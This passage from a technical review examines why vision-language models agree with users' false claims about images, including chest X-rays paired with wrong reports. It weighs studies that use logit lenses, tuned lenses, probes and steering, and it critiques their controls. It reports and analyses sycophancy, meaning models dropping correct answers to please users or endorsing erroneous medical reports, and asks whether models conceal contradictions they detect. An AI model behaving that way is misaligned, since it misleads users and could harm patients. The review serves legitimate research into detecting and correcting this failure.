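- It agreed only with reasoning. Its preference started with its original answer and moved towards the user's.
- It never agreed. Its preference for its original answer was stable.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not fix the outcome in advance. As with Conflict-VQA, sorting the examples by outcome produces part of this pattern. The curves also show that the preference shifted in one direction during the reasoning.

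In failures on factual questions, the most common fault in the text was inconsistency. The reasoning supported another answer, or none, and then the conclusion abruptly switched to the user's answer. This is the closest written equivalent of an override. When reasoning restored a correct answer, the text usually didn't mention the user's suggestion.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied five multimodal models that reason before answering. They used clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that test for racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had first answered correctly. The user named a wrong answer either in the same prompt as the question or after the model had replied. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the user's, averaged over five ways of applying pressure.

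| Model | Claim with the question | Claim after the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 |

Having already given the correct answer protected Grok but not Claude. These rates cannot show whether the mechanism differs when the model has already answered. The user named an answer in both settings, so the rates also don't test how naming one differs from asking "Are you sure?". Flatly stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure overall, ahead of claiming expertise, which fits the idea that most of the effect comes from naming an answer.

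Models nearly always gave in to the false claim in both their reasoning and their final answer, or in neither. The rates for the two differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points when the claim came with the question, and 0.8 when it came later. On clock faces, the first sign of agreement was most often a changed description of the picture, so the model wrote down a false reading before drawing any conclusion. On the stereotype questions, the first sign was more often an acknowledgement of the user's belief. AI judges assigned these labels. Human annotators largely agreed with them on whether a model had given in, but less on where it had begun to.

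To test whether the reasoning determines the answer, Islam and colleagues took cases where a model had given in to all five forms of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, left the image and the user's claim in place, and had it write only the final answer. On the mathematical questions, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. But a correct derivation may well end by stating its result. If so, the model only had to copy it.

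On the pathology images, the same replacement corrected just 31.4% of answers. In most cases, the model still didn't return to the correct conclusion while the user's claim remained in the prompt, even with its own correct reasoning directly before the answer. The models had given in most readily in the cases tested, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be for a typical question.

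## The view that the model never settles on an image-correct answer

A model may respond to a conflict between an image and a text without determining what the image shows. Proponents of this view accept that hidden states carry some trace of the conflict, but they deny that any layer forms a settled image-correct answer that later layers suppress. If they are right, fixing the error requires improving how the model processes or uses the image, because the hidden states contain no settled answer to recover.

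### Registering a conflict and holding an answer

The probes in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) have four outputs, one for "no conflict" and three for different kinds of conflict. If the text gave the wrong color for a red car, even a perfectly accurate probe would reveal only that the picture and the text disagree, not that the car is red. Hua and colleagues used separate probes to detect the mismatch and to identify the picture's content.

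A model needs some information about the picture to detect a conflict with a claim, but that information can be vague. In an invented example, the car in the picture is red, the claim says it is blue, and a hidden state represents it only as some warm colour. The model gives "red", "orange" and "yellow" a probability of 0.30 each and "blue" 0.10. That is enough information to detect the conflict. It also gives "red" a log ratio of +1.10 over "blue", on the measure that Li, Cheng and colleagues used for Conflict-VQA, although the model has not settled on red.

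### Chest X-rays with the wrong report

Some medical systems retrieve a written report and give it to the model along with an X-ray. If the report is wrong, the model should flag the error. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) tested whether models that fail to do so have detected the contradiction but not reported it, or have never resolved the conflict.

They used 738 chest X-rays with their correct reports and made 972 mismatched pairs: 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports, 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports, and 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report. Each model had to start its reply with a verdict of "supports", "contradicts" or "inconclusive" and then explain it. The table gives the percentage of replies with each verdict, as a range over the three kinds of mismatch. The last column gives the AUC of a probe they trained to tell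 matched from mismatched pairs.

| Model | Supports | Contradicts | Inconclusive | Invalid | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4–39.3 | 0 | 0 | 60.7–78.6 | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.4–74.4 | 0 | 0 | 25.6–50.6 | 0.647 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0–99.1 | 0 | 0.4–14.8 | 0–6.2 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2–100 | 0 | 0–0.8 | 0 | 0.654 |

No model answered "contradicts" even once. The zeros mean less for the two LLaVA models, because many of their replies contained no usable verdict.

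The probes read the last token's hidden state in the second-to-last layer. Their scores are only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, but Eldagla and colleagues take them as a sign that the models detect the mismatch. For comparison, BiomedCLIP, a separate model that rates how well a medical image matches a text, reached 0.595 on the InternVL2 test.

However, the probes may not have detected a mismatch at all. The 738 matched X-rays seem to be the same 257 normal and 481 abnormal ones that appear in the first two kinds of mismatch, which are the two that the probes were trained on. In that case, 481 of the 738 mismatched pairs (65.2%) contain a normal report, compared with only 257 of the matched pairs (34.8%). A probe could ignore the X-ray and guess "mismatched" whenever the report is normal. It would be right about 65.2% of the mismatched pairs and 65.2% of the matched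 ones, and for a yes/no cue the AUC is the average of those two rates:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{0.652 + 0.652}{2} = 0.652$$

All four probes scored within 0.014 of this. Eldagla and colleagues leave a text-only control for future work. Without one, their probes are weak evidence that the models register the conflict.

### Looking for a concealed contradiction

Eldagla and colleagues ran their remaining tests only on InternVL2-8B. In the first, they tried to bring out a concealed "contradicts" by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Their vector was the average hidden state for mismatched pairs minus the average for matched pairs, from layers 25 to 31. "Contradicts" stayed at 0% at all six strengths they tried. At the highest strength, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. These percentages would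 fit a sample of 59 prompts, in which case "inconclusive" rose from five replies to ten.

The steering vector may share the probes' weakness. If it was computed from the same pairs, each X-ray appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out. The vector would then mainly reflect that mismatched pairs more often have a normal report. Adding it would be unlikely to make a model object, whether or not the model was concealing anything.

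The second test removed "inconclusive" from the options. InternVL2 then answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3% of the matched pairs. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the vector. But the model still had to judge the report, so a general tendency to endorse reports would affect this test as much as the original one. A choice between two findings, such as "clear lungs" and "fluid around the lungs", would have shown more directly whether the model had formed an answer from the X-ray.

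Eldagla and colleagues also found that text tokens paid slightly less attention to the image in mismatched pairs (AUC 0.438, where 0.5 means no difference). Swapping the image tokens' hidden states between matched and mismatched prompts changed the readout by at most 0.015, with the largest effect at layer 20 and none by layer 30. They conclude that the model partly blocks information from the image and remains uncertain, though they describe the attention result as correlational and the swap result as only suggestive.

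The models' behavior doesn't look much like uncertainty. InternVL2 endorsed at least 97% of the normal reports attached to abnormal X-rays, and Qwen2-VL endorsed nearly everything. The spread of InternVL2's output probabilities didn't distinguish mismatched image-report pairs from matched ones either. The tests failed to find a concealed contradiction, but that doesn't show that the model was in doubt.

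### Whether these models can read X-rays

A model that cannot interpret an X-ray does not form a correct answer from it before agreeing with a false claim. Eldagla and colleagues did not check whether their models could interpret the X-rays, and they list such a check as future work. Other tests suggest that it matters. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on about 41,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA got 26.6% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and Qwen2-VL got 54.7%. MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, got 83.2%, so the questions were answerable.

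In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models whether a finding was present. LLaVA-NeXT did no better than chance when they weighted present and absent findings equally. InternVL2 made errors in 33.9% of its replies, although a model that always said "yes" would have been wrong only about 21% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B confirmed just 20.8% of the findings that were present, because it usually said "no". The same model endorsed almost every report in Eldagla and colleagues' test, so those endorsements don't come from a general habit of saying "yes".

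The X-ray results therefore fit the view that these models never settle on an image-correct answer, but perhaps only because the images are too hard for them. The researchers could rule this out by first showing the model each X-ray without a report and keeping only those it reads correctly. MedGemma would be a better model to test because it would start with more correct answers that a false report could change.

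### Blank images and "split beliefs"

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, originally reported strong evidence for concealment, but later withdrew most of it. They asked models ordinary questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black rectangle. A sensible reply would say that nothing is visible. In the first version, they tested seven models and classified 69.6% of cases as "visual sycophancy" and none as "robust refusal". They said these models had "split beliefs", meaning that the models detected the missing image but invented an answer to satisfy the user.

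Their classification had three steps. The first checked whether the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable than the original photograph did. The second checked whether removing the photograph changed the model's output probabilities. The third compared the model's own reply, $R$, with the most probable of the prepared refusals, $a$:

$$\mathrm{CS} = S(R) - S(a)$$

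Here $S$ is the average log-probability per token, given the black image. If CS was above zero, they counted the case as sycophancy.

The third step went wrong because $R$ could be a refusal. Suppose the model replies, "The image you provided is black, so I can't see a car." If that sentence has an average log-probability of −0.2 and the best prepared refusal has −1.5, CS is +1.3 and an honest reply counts as sycophancy. A model that always chooses its most probable next word will nearly always assign a higher probability to its own sentence than to one somebody else wrote. In the later data, with nine models and 9,000 cases, CS was above zero in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this step. In 4,299 of them, the model had refused to answer.

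The labels for Qwen3-VL-32B revealed the error. The model invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black images, yet the test labelled 98.9% of its cases as sycophancy. In the corrected version, Hong and Quan classify each case by what the reply says, using the existing records to recalculate the results. The share of visual sycophancy fell from 75.9% to 28.1%, and robust refusal rose from zero to 47.8%.

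In the remaining 28.1% of cases, the black image made an admission more likely and changed the output probabilities, but the model still gave an answer. Pixtral-12B did this in 71.8% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 0.9%. Two people who had not worked on the study read a sample of these replies. They agreed on 25 and judged 20 of those to be direct answers with no sign that anything was wrong with the image, so the replies alone would not have revealed that the black image had affected the model's output probabilities.

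Hong and Quan also narrowed the claim they base on their probes, which could detect the blank image at every layer. They had claimed that the models preserve evidence relevant to the question and then ignore it, but now claim only that the models register the blank image. A black rectangle contains no evidence of a car's colour, so an invented "blue" cannot have overridden "red". These cases show that a model can register a problem with its input and still answer as if there were none, but they don't show what happens to an answer that the picture does support.

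The users in this study also didn't pressure the model with an opinion or a false passage, so "sycophancy" here means answering a question that has no visible answer. In another condition, Hong and Quan used a photograph containing none of the objects in the question, which is closer to the case of a user who is mistaken about the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B then accepted the question's assumption 14.3% of the time, far more often than it invented answers about black images.

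### Readable evidence and a tendency to say yes

A model may also hold good evidence about a picture and give an answer that hardly depends on it. An informal experiment from July 2026 found this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with a newer readout called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector change another. For each layer, the lens uses the average effect of the hidden state $h^\ell$ on the final one, $h^L$:

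$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h^{\ell}}\right]$$

It multiplies the hidden state by $\bar J_\ell$ and then scores words with the model's output matrix. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for the average effect of the remaining layers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that the original method averages over all positions in the input, which suits text but not a mixture of image, text and formatting tokens. This matters less in this experiment because a plain logit lens gave much the same result.

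The experimenter asked LLaVA questions such as "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 photographs. LLaVA said "yes" every time, both in the 39 cases where the object was present and in the 39 where it was absent. The image tokens still contained information about whether the object was present. Out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, the word for an object in the picture had a median rank of 16, while the median rank for an absent object was 111 if the question mentioned it and 430 if it did not.

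When the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog?", the model answered correctly 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as correct for a dog. The model therefore had enough information to answer correctly, at least when the question named both objects.

At the answer position, the preference for "yes" was flat in the early layers, began to climb around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curve was almost the same whether the object was present or absent. If the model had formed the correct answer and then overridden it, "no" would have led in the middle layers before "yes" overtook it. "No" never took a lead that later layers could reverse, although the evidence for it was readable at the image tokens.

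*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) borrows two terms from psychology that help here. Sensitivity is how well a system tells two situations apart, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it says "yes". If $e$ is the evidence that the object is present, $k$ its effect on the answer and $b$ a constant preference for "yes", then

$$\text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}) = k\,e + b$$

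Suppose $b$ is 3 and $k\,e$ is +0.5 for a present object and −0.5 for an absent one. The totals are 3.5 and 2.5, so the model says "yes" in both cases. Subtracting 3 would correct the answer for the absent object without restoring anything from an earlier layer.

The experimenter concluded that the tendency to say "yes" overwhelms the evidence. Since the two curves nearly coincide, $k$ also seems to be close to zero for this kind of question, and lowering $b$ alone might not help much. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports that the tendency affects many kinds of yes/no task and that its causes inside the model are poorly understood.

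This evidence comes from one old model and a small set of pictures. The question came before the image, as in Abhinandan and colleagues' tests of the same model, so the tendency to say "yes" may be weaker when the image comes first. The user also never claimed there was a lamp. A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain why a model answers "blue" when asked "What colour is the car?"

### When the image and the text are evenly matched

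Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test with coloured shapes in *When Modalities Conflict*. They showed six LLaVA and Qwen models a coloured shape with a text that described it as a different colour. They made the image harder by shrinking or partly covering the shape, and the text harder by replacing "The square is blue" with a riddle about the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. Each of six colours was the image's answer about as often as it was the text's, so a preference for common words could hardly favour one side on average.

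They measured how uncertain each model was when it had only the text, $H^{(t)}$, or only the image, $H^{(v)}$, using the entropy of its output probabilities. They then calculated the relative difference:

$$\Delta H = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}$$

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, $\Delta H$ is −1, meaning the text is easier. All six models followed the text less often as $\Delta H$ rose. Each had a balance point at which it followed the text and the image equally often. This point was below zero for the Qwen models, so they followed the image more often even when the text was somewhat easier. For the LLaVA models, it was near zero or above.

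Zhang, Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to count how often the leading answer switched between the image's colour and the text's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when $\Delta H$ was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times otherwise. Near the balance point, the gap between the two colours' logits stayed close to zero through many layers. When one source was clearly easier, the model favoured that source's answer from the early or middle layers onwards.

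This is better evidence than the X-ray results that a model can fail to settle, because the researchers focused on items that it answered correctly from the image alone. But the number of switches is a crude measure, since an override and a late correction towards the image each count as one switch too. When two logits are almost equal, tiny changes can also reverse their order without the model having settled on either answer. The long stretch near zero is more informative, because in an override the image-correct answer must first have a clear lead.

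A model may not need to settle on an answer from the image at all. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured how strongly four models preferred each answer with the text alone, the image alone and neither. They used these measurements to predict the preference when both were present:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

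Here $s$ is the log odds of the text's answer over the image's answer. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them, and $\pi_0$ is its preference without either. The researchers fitted the weights on examples where they had either blurred the image or replaced words in the text, but not both. They then used those weights to predict the results for new examples with both degraded. The sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less.

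On undegraded inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because the text states its answer outright. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives the image more weight, as Qwen3.5-4B did. In the red car example, if the image contributes −3 (towards "red") and the text contributes +4 (towards "blue"), then with equal weights and no prior preference the total is +1, and the model answers "blue" with a probability of 73%.

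Barua and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't show when each contribution arrives. If the −3 reached the answer position before the +4, a logit lens would show "red" leading first and then "blue", as in an override. If both arrived together, "red" would never lead. Evidence that models add up the two sources therefore fits either account.

### Why a red car may differ from an X-ray

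Defenders of the override view can reply that a red car is an easy picture. When LLaVA-1.6-7B saw the simplest coloured shapes without any text, its average entropy was about 0.25, roughly equivalent to giving one colour a probability of 93% and another 7%. For the hardest shapes it was above 1.5, roughly equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over four or five words. Hua and colleagues' probes could also recover the content of everyday photographs despite false captions. A model may well settle on "red" for a car even if it never settles on a diagnosis.

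This answers the X-ray results well, but it shows only that the model can settle on a colour when nothing contradicts it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues followed one picture through the layers with three texts. With the hardest text, the model clearly favoured the image's colour. With the intermediate text, the two answers stayed close. With the plain false statement, which is the closest to a user saying "The car is blue", the model quickly favoured the text's colour and stayed with it.

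## What a layer-by-layer readout can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for and against the three accounts comes from the logit lens. At a middle layer, "red" can score higher than "blue", or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to the car. The strength of the evidence depends on how common those reasons are and whether a study has ruled them out.

### Errors of the logit lens

The output matrix normally receives hidden states from the last layer, and those from earlier layers can have a different format. In Pythia-12B, a text model, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the hidden state's components drifts from layer to layer. The lens also skips the remaining layers. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the output matrix may not work properly without it.

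This matters more in some models than in others. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. A lens with that fault would return "blue" at the word "blue" in the user's message, whatever the model was computing there. At the answer position of a chat model, where the input is a formatting marker, it would return nonsense instead of a colour.

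Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some of them whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each word over a large body of text, then compared this with the same average for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, or on average a factor of 16 to 32 in a word's probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison differed by only 0.0068 bits.

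A bias of this kind shifts every log ratio. Suppose that at layer 20 the lens doubles the probability of "red" and halves that of "blue" in every prompt. The log ratio then rises by $\log 4 = 1.39$ whatever the picture shows, which is more than the whole lead of +1.10 in the red car example. If the bias fades by the last layer, the lead fades with it, and the curve looks like an override. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average log ratio at the same layer in comparable prompts where the picture supports neither answer:

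$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell - \bar r_\ell^{\,\text{control}}$$

Halawi and colleagues made a similar correction in their text-only experiments. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct only if the true label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. By that standard, "red" has to score higher than it usually does, so a general preference for the word doesn't help.

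### What the tuned lens is trained to show

The tuned lens removes much of this error. It uses a constant vector to replace the missing average contribution and a matrix to translate between formats. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they erased directions in the hidden state one at a time. The directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output also tended to be the ones that most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In a related test on Pythia-160M, the lens and the model responded less similarly in early layers than in late ones, so early readings are less reliable.

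Training the tuned lens to match the model's final output creates a different problem. A middle-layer state may contain a weak trace of "blue" from the user's message, which later layers usually strengthen, and the lens may learn to strengthen it at once. If the model's own output matrix gives "red" a logit of 11 and "blue" 10, and the lens's correction adds 3 to "blue", the tuned lens shows "blue" ahead by 2, while the logit lens shows "red" ahead by 1.

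Both readings may be right. The logit lens estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer, and the tuned lens estimates what it will answer at the end. The override view is about the first of these, so testing it depends on the logit lens, which is the less reliable of the two.

A tuned lens can anticipate only some of what the model's later layers compute, because it applies a fixed matrix to a single hidden state and cannot look up a word in the prompt. If the state holds only a reference such as "the option the user named", as Chen, Ying and colleagues' results suggest, a tuned lens could not turn it into "blue".

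Results from text models are also fairly reassuring. Belrose and colleagues repeated Halawi and colleagues' experiment with a tuned lens on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. Readings from an early layer were still more accurate than the final output when the examples in the prompt were wrong. The lens that Feng and colleagues trained also showed no clear early lead for the user's answer in Qwen2.5-7B.

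Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, here "blue", an early lead for "red" is stronger evidence under a tuned lens than under a logit lens. An early lead for "blue" is weaker evidence, since it may only reflect that training.

### Tuned lenses on models that take images

No study appears to have used a tuned lens as its main method for vision-language models given false claims. The closest result is a supporting check in *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which applied a tuned lens to Hulu-Med 4B, a 36-layer medical model. The check paired radiology images with a sentence asserting the wrong one of two possible answers. Without that sentence, the correct answer led at every layer. When the sentence was included, the correct answer led at first, but the wrong one overtook it between layers 18 and 25 (relative depth 0.50 to 0.69).

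This pattern looks like an override, and the lens's training should have made it less likely to appear. But Zhu and colleagues kept only questions on which the misleading text changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. Only the correct answer's early lead is informative, and it may not come from the image. The correct answer was ahead even in the first layers, when the answer position had probably received little visual information. If one of the two answers was correct more often than the other, a general preference for that answer would produce the same lead.

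The timing is also uncertain. The attention heads whose removal most reduced the effect of the misleading text were in layers 12 to 22, so the text was probably having an effect several layers before the lens showed the answers changing places.

A lens also depends on the data used to fit it. Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs on text, the only input their models take. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They also used only text, both to fit the lenses and to measure how well they predict the final output. Fitting on text determines the correction only along directions in which hidden states vary when a model processes text. An image may move the state at the answer position in other directions, where the correction is largely arbitrary.

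A lens fitted to one model can still work after that model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues fitted one to the text model LLaMA-13B, and it worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. But that test involved no images. A direct check would be to run the lens on image prompts without false claims and measure, at each layer, how far its probabilities are from the model's final ones.

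### Searching many layers

Researchers often ask whether "red" led at any layer in a given range. The more layers they search, the more likely they are to find a lead by chance. If each of ten layers independently showed the true answer by chance 10% of the time, the probability that at least one did so would be

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} = 0.65$$

If "red" has a 10% chance of ranking first at each layer, and the layers are independent, it has a 98% chance of ranking first in at least one of 36 layers. The 10% rate applies when "red" has to score higher than nine other colours. If it only has to score higher than "blue", and the model has no information about either, the rate is 50% per layer, and "red" is almost certain to lead in at least one of ten layers.

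Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the running sum from the layers before it. Belrose and colleagues found that a correction fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss. If ten layers behave like three independent groups, the 65% falls to 27%, and if they behave as one group, it falls to 10%. Nobody knows in advance where a given model lies between these values, so the formula cannot give the chance rate for a real study.

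Nooralahzadeh and colleagues required a lead to last for two layers. With ten independent layers, this would reduce the chance rate from 65% to 8%. It helps less when neighbouring layers are similar, because an accidental lead at one layer then tends to persist at the next.

In vision-language models, an answer can gain and lose the lead between layers even when nobody has made a false claim. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models whether a given object was in a photograph and used their tuned lenses to track the probability of "yes" across layers. It fluctuated considerably through the early and middle layers before settling. When the researchers added noise to the photographs, the models answered "no" more often, but "yes" often remained probable in the middle layers. If the object is present, that curve looks like a late-layer override of the correct answer, although nothing in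 the prompt contradicts that answer.

The leading answer also changed more often when the picture was noisier or the object less prominent. This could distort a comparison between failures and successes. If models agree with false claims mainly when the picture is hard to read, the leading answer will change more often in failures for that reason alone, and some of those changes will look as if the model had the correct answer and then lost it.

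The best control is to run the same search where "red" cannot come from the picture. A researcher could keep the question and the claim that the car is blue, swap in an equally clear picture of a green car, and count how often "red" still leads "blue" at some layer. Suppose this happens in 45% of the control runs and in 60% of the failures with a red car. If chance leads are equally common in both, the share $f$ of failures with a genuine lead satisfies

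$$f + 0.45\,(1-f) = 0.60$$

so $f$ is 27%, less than half of the 60% that the search seemed to show. Researchers can also choose the layer on one half of the items and report results from the other half. Zhou and colleagues' requirement that a probe be right on 90% of held-out photographs reduces false hits, but it does not measure how many remain.

### Which tokens count as "red"

A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "red", "Red" and each of these with a leading space, and each token has its own row in the output matrix and so its own score. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the best of six forms so that they don't miss an answer whose spelling changes between layers. But which answer leads can depend on whether the researcher compares the best forms or adds the forms up. Suppose three forms of "red" have a probability of 0.10 each and a single form of "blue" has 0.20. "Blue"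 leads by 0.20 to 0.10 if the researcher compares the best forms, but "red" leads by 0.30 to 0.20 if they add them up. Under both rules, an answer with more forms in the vocabulary has an advantage.

Fedzechkina and colleagues used Qwen3-VL's final scores to predict how much noise they had added to a picture. With the scores for only the top "yes" and "no" tokens, the error was 0.78, where 1.00 is the error from always guessing the average. With the scores for every spelling of "yes" and "no", about a dozen tokens, the error fell to 0.10. The scores for different spellings must therefore respond differently to the picture, so a lens that tracks one spelling of each word may show a change of answer when only the spelling has changed.

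An answer that takes several tokens is also harder to read out, because the hidden state at the answer position predicts only the first of them. Researchers can instead supply the whole answer and average the log-probabilities of its tokens, as Zhu and colleagues did when they measured the model's final preference. This can favour long words. If a vocabulary splits "turquoise" in two, the model might give the first piece a probability of 0.10 and the second, given the first, 0.99. The average log-probability is then equivalent to about 0.31 per token, which is higher than 0.20 for "blue", although the model is about twice as likely to say "blue".

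Using option letters as answers avoids differences in answer length, but it delays the layer at which the answer can be read. To answer "B", a model has to match the colour to its letter, so "red" may lead the other colours in an earlier layer than "B" leads the other letters. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the right letter was absent from middle layers even when the prompt contained no opinion. That absence is therefore poor evidence that the model has no answer yet. A study with lettered options should also rotate the letters, so that a bias towards "A" cannot favour either the correct answer or the false claim.

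### A lens hit and a probe hit

Detecting "red" with a probe is weaker evidence about the model's answer than detecting it with the logit lens, because a probe can find "red" in forms that the model's own output step would not decode as "red".

The difference can be large. When Qwen3-VL was asked about something else, Fedzechkina and colleagues' probe could still tell from the hidden state at the answer position whether a photograph contained a person, with 94% accuracy (chance is 50%). Using the final scores for the top "yes" and "no" tokens instead gave 50% accuracy. The hidden state evidently contains many details about the picture that are not candidate answers. If a probe finds "red" there while the model answers "blue", "red" may be one of those details.

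In the same experiment, a small neural network given only the changes in the "yes" and "no" scores from layer to layer could detect the unmentioned person with 90% accuracy. Small rises and dips in a lens curve can therefore reflect parts of the scene that are irrelevant to the question, so researchers should not interpret each one as a step towards the answer.

### Evidence in the image tokens

Veikherman and colleagues combined the two kinds of readout to study errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used about 6,000 photographs, and their prompts listed the possible answers and contained no false claims. They wanted to know how many errors were utilisation failures, in which the model had encoded the evidence for the correct answer but did not use it successfully.

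At each layer, they rank the whole vocabulary for every image token that covers the object. For a red traffic light, they take the best-ranked of four forms of "red" and calculate

$$s_\ell = \frac{\text{rival colour tokens ranked below the best form of "red"}}{\text{all rival colour tokens}}$$

They average this score over the object's tokens to get one number per layer. A classifier then uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether evidence for "red" is present. They trained it on values that human annotators had marked as present or absent. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and both probes have to succeed.

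Random rankings would give an average raw score of 0.8, not 0.5, because a word such as "red" is scored by the best of its four forms, while each form of a rival word counts separately. The classifier can adjust for this because it receives scores for both correct and incorrect colours. Ranking a word against its rivals worked much better than using the word's own probability. For colours in LLaVA, ranking had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for probability.

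Using all layers at once avoids having to pick the best one, and no single layer would have worked everywhere. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence of material was already strong in early layers, while evidence of colour rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects built up more gradually.

This method gave the estimates of 84.4% of errors for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. To calculate the lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object until it was visibly degraded but still recognisable, and ran the probes again. Let $\mu$ be the true share of utilisation failures among the errors, $m$ the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and $q$ that share after the noise. They assume that when evidence is truly absent, the probes come up empty at least as often as they do on the noisy pictures. It follows that

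$$m \ge q\,(1-\mu), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu \ge 1-\frac{m}{q}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 0.156, and the published bound implies that $q$ is about 0.69.

The bounds depend on that assumption, which nobody can check directly because there are no labels for when evidence is truly absent. It is plausible when the model has failed to encode an object at all, but less certain for a reddish-orange object, whose tokens might favour "red" enough to trigger the classifier without settling the colour. If the probes detected nothing in only half of the cases without evidence, the bounds would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. At 30%, LLaVA's would be 48% and Qwen's would disappear. The result for LLaVA is therefore fairly robust, while the one for Qwen depends much more on the probes.

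A high score also doesn't mean that "red" came first. There are 11 colours, so "red" could rank above nine of the other ten and score 0.9 while ranking below "green", the wrong answer the model gave. Running the same classifier on the model's wrong answer would show how often the image tokens supported that answer just as well.

Even if "red" clearly outranks the alternatives in these tokens, that is not yet an answer to the question. Image tokens that come before the question cannot depend on it, so their hidden states are the same whether the user asks about the car's colour, the car's shape or a tree behind it. In one of Veikherman and colleagues' examples, the tokens covering a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. To answer, the model still has to select the right object and property and bring the result to the answer position.

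For the same reason, the readings would be identical whether the model outputs "red" or agrees with a later false claim and outputs "blue". High scores would suggest that the model encoded the colour, but they would fit all three accounts of what happens next.

The model can use some of this evidence. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. Three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the change multiplied attention to the object by about seven before rescaling. A larger increase might have corrected more, but they limited it because it also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

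### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to find "red" in the middle layers before the model says "blue" should include:

- a run with the picture and question but no claim, to confirm that the model can answer from the image
- the same prompt with an equally clear picture of a third colour, searched over the same layers by the same rule
- a balanced design in which each colour is the image-correct answer as often as it is the claimed one
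- one rule for spellings and multi-token answers, fixed in advance and applied to both colours
- results from both lenses, with the tuned lens fitted without false claims and checked on image prompts
- a count of individual failures in which "red" led, on items that played no part in choosing the layers

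## Whether the decoded answer affects the output

Even if a study passes all of these checks, and "red" leads in the middle layers because the car is red, the layers above may not use that information. The override view also requires that the model would have answered "red" if the late layers had not changed the answer.

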